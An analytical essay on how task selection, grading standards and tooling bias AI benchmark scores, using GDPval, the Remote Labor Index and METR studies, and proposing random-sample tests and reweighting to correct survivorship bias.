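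Replacing the graders can matter just as much. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree overall with human decisions about earlier models. When the judge assessed GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the share that human graders accepted. In one project that shows how this might happen, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which anyone looking only at the picture would have missed.

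GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both rely on people comparing a model's work with a professional's, so their grading methods are more alike than their scores. But a GDPval expert chooses the better of two pieces of work, and a client might have rejected both. Graders for the Remote Labor Index know which work is the freelancer's, and in the original study they spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time.

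Even so, grading probably accounts for less than half of the gap between these two tests. If the human graders had been as lenient as the automated judge, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 18% on the freelance projects, still far below 85%. The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing. The Remote Labor Index leans toward 3D models, animation and interior design, because graders must judge the results by looking or listening in a web browser.

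That requirement was for convenience, but it probably made the test harder for AI. It ruled out back-end programming, the behind-the-scenes part of a website or app, and programming is one of the things current models do best. Convenience more often favors tasks that suit AI, such as the easily scored programming problems in other suites. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with people, which might be even harder for AI. We therefore can't tell whether its 15.8% is too high or too low for remote work as a whole.

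The tools a model has also affect its score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's video games in the standard set-up, which lets it keep notes, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks with one company's agent software and 20.4% with another's. A low score can therefore reflect poor tools as well as unfamiliar work.

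All three tests of professional work give the model clear instructions and then have it work alone, which makes models look more useful than they would be in an ordinary job. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually have to ask what a client wants, respond to feedback, and keep a company's policies in mind. When GDPval's designers gave models less context, the models did worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even an AI with a perfect score on such tests might not be able to take over whole professions, though it would change how people in them work.

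### Code that works and code that people would accept

Programming offers a cleaner way to study grading, because researchers can judge the same code by automatic tests and by human review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in August 2025 in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. It gave 18 tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Some lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, and some was poorly written.

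METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four programmers who maintain projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers were also strict with human work, approving only 68% of 47 changes that the projects had previously accepted. METR's estimate of about half already allows for this strictness. But the estimate doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had no chance to revise it after criticism, as a human programmer would.

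Something like selection also happens within a single task. Automatic tests record whether code works but not whether another programmer could understand and maintain it, much as some medieval manuscripts record the pitches of a piece but not its rhythms. Maintainability matters to a company deciding how much programming to hand over to AI, and some newer benchmarks try to measure it. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis now runs, grades solutions to its 132 tasks on whether a maintainer would accept the change.

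### Why the mix of tasks matters

Success rates differ between tasks even within one kind of job at one company. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, completed 79% of the research tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Because scores on monitoring and coding tasks differ by 54 points, moving a tenth of a benchmark from one kind of task to the other changes the overall score by 5.4 points. A test with four monitoring tasks for every coding task would give 68%, while the reverse mix would give 36%. Neither figure is OpenAI's success rate at research in general. Its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but researchers had chosen which tasks to give them. If researchers keep for themselves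 the work they expect AI to do badly, the success rate across all tasks of that length is lower.

Success also varies widely by field in Agents' Last Exam. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models on far more programming-like work than specialized professional work. If they are right, suites built mainly from programming tasks overstate success in other fields.

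Suites can also understate what AI can do when designers keep questions that models failed. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the set should be harder for AI than easy questions in general. Yet the five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably even lower. A list of simple mistakes that models have made can therefore make AI look much less capable than it is, especially once better models have replaced the ones that made them.

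The same models averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues counted an answer only if the model was right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question. Small error rates add up this way. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. A user with one question may care about the single-try score, but consistency matters more for a company that wants AI to process thousands of forms.

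Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. This fits the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is visual. It also suggests that missing visual tasks are likely to change the verdict most. Adding more legal memos to a suite full of reports might barely move its score, but adding floor plans and animations could lower it a lot.

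The missing tasks therefore change the verdict on AI's level of ability. AI can score 85% on research and writing tasks and 6% on design projects, and neither number describes digital work in general. Leaving tasks out doesn't always make AI look better, since some suites overrepresent tasks that models fail at. Claims about the level of ability are safest when they specify the kind of work, the grading standard and the tools.

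### Do the rankings survive?

Rankings should depend less on which tasks are selected if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. The results for Agents' Last Exam allow a rough check. Sun and colleagues ran 14 models with the same agent software on a set of easier tasks and a set chosen to cover all 55 fields. The rank correlation between the pass rates on the two sets is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the first two places on both sets, and MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.3 took the last two.

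Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern across separate benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). One general factor influenced models' scores most. A second factor distinguished Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. A suite that leaves out vision could therefore favor Claude while still separating strong models from weak ones.

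A benchmark can rank AI models fairly well even when its grading is too inaccurate to show how much work they can do. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index greatly overstated the newest models' success, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from human graders.

But a high correlation across a wide range of models can hide a weaker one among the best models. Among the five models that did best on the easier tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the correlation between the two sets is only about 0.58. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but we would expect a drop. The weakest models are so far behind that almost any test will rank them last, while the leaders are close enough for a few tasks to change their order.

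The top models have scored very close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March the top models from four companies were within 25 Elo points of one another in a ranking based on users' votes. With a 25-point gap, people should prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time. In the current version of Agents' Last Exam, first and fourth place differ by four tasks out of 122.

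Different tests of professional work now produce clearly different leaders. Five models with high scores on Agents' Last Exam also appear near the top of Artificial Analysis's ratings for GDPval tasks:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 1733 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 1866 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 1856 |
| Muse Wonder | 38.5% | 1770 |
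| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 36.1% | 1746 |

Four of the models rank in a consistent order on both tests, but Gemini 4 Carbon is first on one and last on the other. On GDPval-AA, the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek is within the margin of error, but the gap between Gemini and Opus 5.5 is larger. At those ratings, experts or other judges should prefer Opus's work to Gemini's about two-thirds of the time. Snorkel AI also lists the leaders of 17 other benchmarks, and nine different models lead at least one, partly because not every model was tested on every benchmark.

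Two tests from one company make it possible to calculate how a change of mix would reverse a ranking. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6% on legal work and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26.8%. On tax work, Surge AI found the opposite: 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.8% for Sonnet. If w is the share of legal tasks in a combined test, the two models tie when:

36.6w + 4.8(1 − w) = 26.8w + 10.8(1 − w)

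GPT-6 Astra leads if more than about 38% of the tasks are legal, and Sonnet leads if fewer are. Both versions of the benchmark could be carefully made and fairly graded, and a law firm and an accounting firm would be right to choose different models.

Even tests within a single field can rank models differently. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 56% to 37% on one coding test and 62% to 54% on another, but lost by 68% to 72% on a third. The newer model leads by about eight points on average across the three, but a company that relied on the third test alone would have kept the older one.

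Biased task selection is unlikely to make a weak model rank above one of the leaders, so users can use a broad suite to decide which models are worth considering. They can't reliably use it to pick the best of the leading models for work that the suite leaves out.

### Is progress as fast as it looks?

Scores have risen on tests of other kinds of work, not just on programming tests. If the missing tasks had been hiding a lack of progress, we would expect those other scores to have stayed flat. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the best published result on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 84.9%. On the Remote Labor Index, which has little conventional programming, the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026.

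Which test shows faster progress depends on how we measure it. GDPval rose by 37 points and the Remote Labor Index by only 13, but the GDPval score didn't quite double, while the other grew more than sixfold. Percentage points tend to make progress look slow near the bottom of the scale, and ratios make it look slow near the top. A fairer comparison uses the odds, which are the number of successes for each failure:

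| | Odds at the start | Odds at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6 / 52.4 = 0.91 | 84.9 / 15.1 = 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| Remote Labor Index | 6 / 234 = 0.026 | 38 / 202 = 0.19 | 7.3 times |

By this measure, the two improved by similar amounts over similar periods, though their levels differ greatly. The second figure is rough because only six projects succeeded at the start.

Some of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index came from better set-ups. Brand and Burnham report that in the first round models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30 per project for the original tests. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized their drafts. The spending limit was $150 for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others. But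 these resources don't explain all the progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same set-up apart from the agent software, with a smaller budget than Fable 5, and scored 6.25% and 8.33%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 also had more time and software than the first models, but it scored only 3.75%.

Changes to the tasks can also look like progress. Snorkel AI gives GPT-6 Astra a pass rate of 34.2% on the original public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The model scored 42.6% on the revised set. The original set had 152 tasks and the revised set has 122, so both rates correspond to 52 passes. The model seems to have gained more than eight points only because the revised set contained fewer tasks that it failed. Comparing GPT-5.5's 24.0% in June with Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% on the revised set would overstate the improvement. On the original tasks, the best score rose to 38.2%, which is still a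 large gain in a few months.

Failure-filtered tests have their own problem, because scores start near zero by design and have a lot of room to rise. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam. This was real progress on those questions, but models couldn't have gained 30 points on the easier questions the designers threw out, because they were already answering most of them correctly.

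In METR's study, the share of AI code that maintainers would accept rose nearly ten percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed automatic tests. METR considered this result only suggestive. If it holds up, grading by automatic tests has led programming benchmarks to exaggerate how fast AI is becoming useful to programmers, as well as how useful it already is.

The evidence therefore supports rapid progress well beyond the programming tasks that dominate many suites, but not the same rate of progress across all work. The largest uncertainty is about tasks that all three professional benchmarks exclude, such as tutoring a student or managing a team over several months. Models may be improving at these as fast as at design and report writing, or much more slowly, and we can't determine which from scores on the included tasks.

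## How could the bias in benchmark suites be tested and corrected?

The most direct test is to draw tasks at random from a broad list of work, have AI models attempt them, and compare the results with the same models' scores on an existing suite. If the survivorship hypothesis is right, the filters that tasks pass through to enter a suite favor tasks that models do well, so models should do worse on the random sample. But scores can also differ because of grading, or because developers trained models on tasks like those in the suite, so a good test has to separate these effects from survivorship bias.

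### A test with 400 random tasks

Suppose the target population is all the work that people in the United States do on computers, measured in hours. Researchers could draw an occupation 400 times, with each occupation's chance proportional to the hours people work in it, and pick one of its duties each time. They would then ask someone in that job to describe the last time they performed the duty and share the files they used. They would keep a task in the sample even if no computer program could score it.

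Asking for the most recent occasion leaves workers less room to choose. Such choices were a problem in METR's (2026) experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. The programmers submitted their own tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR was probably missing the tasks on which AI helped most, so its estimate of the speedup was probably too low.

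A random draw also limits researchers' influence over the choice of tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) first tested a method for applying legal rules on three tasks that suited it. The paper then picked six more at random from a pool of 153, and fixed the choice before anyone read the task descriptions. On simple tasks of classifying a single clause, the method's advantage over ordinary models shrank to between one and three percentage points.

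Once the models have finished, people with experience in each occupation grade the work without knowing whether a person or a model did it. They grade the models' work on the suite's tasks too. Before any model starts, other reviewers mark which of the 400 random tasks the suite's rules would have admitted. That gives four success rates for each model, shown here with invented numbers:

| Tasks and grading | Success rate | Likely reason for the drop |
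|---|---|---|
| Suite's tasks, automatic scoring | 85% | |
| Suite's tasks, human graders | 75% | Lenient scoring |
| Random tasks that the suite would admit, human graders | 70% | Training on the suite or on similar tasks |
| All random tasks, human graders | 40% | Selection of tasks |

Suppose a suite would have admitted 100 of 400 tasks, and a model succeeds on 70 of those 100 and on 90 of the other 300. Its success rate is 70% on the admitted tasks but 40% on all 400. The survivorship hypothesis predicts this drop.

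If the model had done equally well on both groups, the result would count against the hypothesis, even if the suite's published score was far too high. If it had done better on the tasks the suite would reject, the suite would be understating the model's ability. Tests that keep only questions models have failed might produce this result.

Without the middle rows, readers could easily blame selection for everything. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a case in which language models scored 95% in evaluation but 34% in deployment. It attributes the gap partly to assumptions about the tasks and partly to assumptions about what counts as a good outcome.

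With 400 independent tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about five percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049

A 30-point gap would be obvious, but a three-point gap could easily be chance. Halving the margin would take 1,600 tasks.

The margin is wider if tasks come in groups. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that tasks from one source can share features, such as a codebase, that make them easier or harder for every model. Suppose the 400 tasks come from 40 employers, ten from each, and the model's success on any two tasks from the same employer has a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then only as informative as about 210 independent tasks, and the margin grows to nearly seven points. Taking one task from each of 400 employers would be better, but recruiting them would be much harder.

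The same sample could test whether a suite ranks models correctly, but agreement between two rankings can be misleading. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) examined how many randomly drawn subtasks it takes to get similar rankings of 45 language models. It warns that when most models fail most subtasks, they tie, so the rankings match whichever subtasks are drawn. A random sample that is too hard to separate the models might therefore seem to confirm a suite's ranking.

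### Where would the tasks come from?

The test needs a sampling frame, and each of the three obvious candidates leaves something out.

| Frame | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational task lists | Include duties whether or not anyone has tried AI on them | Give only a short description of each duty |
| Employers' work records | Contain real files and real results | Miss unrecorded work and employers that refuse to take part |
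| Logs of AI use | Contain real requests in large numbers | Miss tasks that people never bring to AI or have stopped bringing |

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, is the best of the three for judging how much paid work AI can do. But an entry such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" is too general to use as a test task. Somebody has to supply the company, the accounts and the mistake to correct, and those choices can make the task easy or hard. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) drew a simple random sample of 200 duties from the full list, but it avoided this step by having people score only the written descriptions. No model attempted the work.

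Employers' records supply the missing detail, but someone still has to decide which files belong to a task. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructs a pharmaceutical business from records donated by a company. Two industry experts each wrote eight tasks based on real events there, and each separately assembled files for every task. Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 percentage points, more than the sampling error for 400 independent tasks.

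Hua and Lian also compared how agents performed with these prepared sets of files and with the whole reconstructed company. When an agent found the evidence it needed, it passed almost equally often in both. Much of the difficulty of office work may therefore lie in finding the right document, and a benchmark that supplies the document removes that difficulty.

### The survivors in the logs

Logs seem to be the easiest sampling frame because AI companies already have millions of requests, but they underrepresent the tasks models fail at, since people stop asking for them. Suppose users bring a model 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones each month, and it succeeds on 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If disappointed users then stop bringing half of the hard tasks, the model succeeds on 105 of 150, or 70%, although it hasn't improved.

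Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this bias in their data in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They estimated how long a person would need for tasks that Claude completes successfully half the time. The estimate was 3.5 hours for requests that businesses send through Anthropic's programming interface and about 19 hours for conversations on Claude.ai, though the latter required extrapolation. METR's fixed set of software tasks gave two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the requests.

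Selection probably explains only part of the difference. On Claude.ai, people can break a long job into steps and correct mistakes as they go. Claude also estimated the task lengths and judged whether it had succeeded. Some users are also better at getting results. Anthropic found in March 2026 that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, which their choice of tasks didn't explain.

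More cases can drop out when researchers analyze the logs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports how often agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks, but excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 50 of 100 sessions succeed, 30 fail and 20 are unclear, excluding the unclear ones gives a success rate of 62.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate without human help of 35% for tasks of that length in October, up from 13% in March.

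Turning logs into a benchmark filters them again. For *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 5,291 tasks that employees of an AI startup had given to its internal agent. They removed tasks that had missing files, depended on a network connection, or made no sense on their own, among others, which left 852 (16%). The startup has records of what its agent did with the other 4,439. People could grade a random sample from each group to find out whether the filters favored tasks that the agent did well.

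### What workers thought of the results

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, have come closest to the test described above. They started with O*NET's 18,786 duties and kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote short examples of the duties, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that they came from AI. By July 2026 the ratings covered 6,648 duties.

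In 60% of the 60,845 ratings, the answer was good enough to use without edits. In 49.7% it was at least as good as an average worker's, and in 27% it was better. The share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

The success rate for computer and mathematical work was 55.6%, slightly below the overall rate of 60%. This is evidence against one simple version of the survivorship hypothesis, in which suites overstate AI's ability because they contain too much computing. Computing supplied about 9% of the ratings. If it had supplied 45%, its share of the agent-benchmark matches, the overall rate would have fallen to about 58%.

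This result may not apply to the coding agents that companies now use. The models gave written answers of at most 700 words, while a coding agent can run its program and fix the errors. The computing examples would also have taken a person 20 hours on average, compared with three hours for those in office and administrative support.

The study also can't show whether suites choose the easier tasks within each field. Every example had to contain all the necessary information and call for a written answer, and GPT-5 replaced those that didn't. Loosely specified duties therefore became well-specified tasks before any model was tested on them. The raters chose which duties to evaluate, and nearly every answer had only one rater, so we can't tell how often two workers would have disagreed. Careful ratings are also hard to get from thousands of strangers. Mertens and colleagues discarded about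 43% of the original data because of quality problems and collected it again.

Mertens and colleagues did find one large difference from an existing benchmark, METR's software and research tasks. In their own data, a task that takes a person ten times as long has a success rate about seven points lower, for example 53% instead of 60%. In METR's tasks the effect was four times as strong on the log-odds scale, which would lower 60% to 34%. They suggest that the kind of task matters, since METR's tasks more often have a definite right answer. If so, software benchmarks are a poor guide to how well AI does longer work in other fields.

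### Correcting a score by reweighting

Some of the bias can be corrected without new tasks. In the made-up example from the beginning, well-specified tasks are 20% of all work but 80% of a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 400 items, and the model succeeds on 256 of the 320 well-specified ones and 24 of the 80 loosely specified ones, for a score of 70%.

To reweight the score, we divide each type's true share by its share of the benchmark. A well-specified item then counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of an item, and a loosely specified one counts as 0.8/0.2 = 4:

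(256 × 0.25 + 24 × 4) / 400 = (64 + 96) / 400 = 40%

To estimate a model's true success rate, evaluators can weight its score on each type of task by that type's share of real use. Statisticians call this method post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it after rewriting benchmark questions in different styles. Some questions were harder to rewrite without changing their meaning, which could have left too many easy ones, so the paper weighted each level of difficulty by its share of the original set. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish scores weighted by the mix of tasks in a few typical settings where people use AI.

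The correction makes the score less precise because the 80 loosely specified items determine most of it. The margin of error is about eight points, compared with five for a random sample of 400. The correction also assumes that those 80 items are typical of loosely specified work. If the designers had picked easier ones and the model had succeeded on half of them, the corrected score would be 56%.

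Reweighting fails completely when the benchmark has no items of a given type. If it had only well-specified tasks, the model would score 80%, and the weight for the missing type would be 0.8 divided by zero. The true rate would be 0.2 × 80% plus 0.8 times an unknown number between 0% and 100%, so it could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

Reweighting cannot correct for fields of work that a benchmark leaves out, and real benchmarks often leave some out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* finds that SWE-bench covers three of 23 fields, and that all 43 benchmarks it examines together leave ten empty. Researchers could merge an empty field with a similar one, but they would be guessing that models do equally well in both.

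### How many kinds of task are missing?

Chao1, the formula for estimating lost songs, could also estimate the minimum number of missing task types, with benchmarks in place of manuscripts. For example, if 90 task types appear in exactly one benchmark and 45 in exactly two, the estimate is that at least 90² / (2 × 45) = 90 types are missing.

Hajič and Moss count a chant once per manuscript, however often it appears there. The same rule would suit benchmarks, so WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks would count as one sighting of online shopping. But benchmarks aren't independent, because some reuse material from earlier ones, much as scribes copied from one another. If 15 of the 45 types found in two benchmarks were there only because one had copied the other, the correct counts would be 105 types found in one benchmark and 30 found in two. The estimate of unseen types would then double to about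 184.

Historians have no complete list of medieval songs to check such an estimate against, but O*NET comes close to one for paid work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* counts 5,806 duties that involve using a computer. Suppose benchmarks covered 600 of them and Chao1 put the minimum number missing at 200. The list would show that about 5,200 were missing, which would suggest that most duties had little or no chance of getting into a benchmark.

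*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses related methods to estimate how much knowledge a language model has that has not appeared in its outputs. Even a good estimate of this hidden knowledge provides no information about the tasks that benchmarks omit.

Unseen-species models cannot detect tasks that benchmarks could never include. For example, a manager's decision may take years to prove right or wrong, and no hospital would let an untested model break bad news to a patient as an experiment. *The Statistical Compass* notes that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types," and these tasks, like music that had no chance of getting into a surviving book, leave no trace in the counts.

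Testing the estimate on later benchmarks, as Cuthbert tested his on newly found manuscripts, wouldn't solve this. If the later benchmarks used the same filters as the earlier ones, they would leave out the same tasks, and the estimate could match them accurately while missing most of the work people do.

### When to stop collecting

Hajič and Moss concluded that it was too early to stop cataloging chant, because the share of newly entered chants that were unfamiliar had held steady for decades instead of falling. Benchmark researchers could apply the same rule by listing benchmarks in order of publication and recording the share of task types in each that are new. A steady share would mean that new benchmarks are still adding variety. A falling share would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that benchmarks have covered most kinds of work or that designers keep returning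 to the same few websites and code collections.

The number of sources can also be a misleading guide to coverage. Hajič and Moss's data include 263 different offertory verses from only 13 manuscripts, yet the catalog may cover as many as 90% of all offertory verses, because few appear in just one manuscript. The data include only 38 different second alleluia verses from 29 manuscripts, and coverage is at most 20%. Similarly, a field of work could appear in many benchmarks and still be poorly covered if each contains different tasks from it.

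Estimating a success rate doesn't require finding every type of task, though. A random sample of 400 tasks would miss most of the 5,806 duties and still give the overall rate to within about five percentage points. Researchers should therefore base the sample size on the precision they need, and use stopping rules when a collection is meant to include every type of task.

### Is the test worth its cost?

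Grading would be the main expense. If five models each attempted 400 random tasks and 400 from the suite, and three people spent an hour each grading every piece of work, as GDPval's graders roughly did, the grading would take 12,000 hours. At $100 an hour, midway between the two rates that METR has paid programmers, it would cost $1.2 million. Testing only two models would cost $480,000, which is a lot for a university team but not for a leading AI company.

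Automated judges would be cheaper, but they are reliable only for some kinds of work. Zhong and colleagues compared an AI judge with people on 24 written results and 24 visual ones. The rank correlation was 0.79 for the written work and −0.26 for the visual work, where the judge tended to prefer what people liked less. The samples are small, but people should keep grading floor plans and slides for now.

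If human graders disagree because of random errors, this would make survivorship bias harder to detect but wouldn't create it. For example, if graders make the wrong decision 10% of the time, a true success rate of 70% will look like 66% and a true rate of 40% will look like 42%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. Consistent prejudice is more serious, for example if graders dislike unfamiliar answers and the random sample has more of them.

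Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Zhong and colleagues didn't release their tasks because they contain internal company information, so outsiders can't check them. Employers with the most sensitive work, such as banks and hospitals, are the most likely to refuse to take part, which would bias the sample again. Keeping tasks secret does have the benefit of preventing developers from training on them. An independent evaluator could run the models inside each company and publish only the scores and the rules for choosing tasks.

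A smaller study could provide much of the benefit by sampling only the work that suites leave out. In the example where the benchmark has no loosely specified tasks, researchers could draw 100 such tasks at random and have people grade the model's results. If the model succeeded on 30, combining this with its 80% on well-specified tasks would give an overall success rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about seven points. Without the sample, the overall rate could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.
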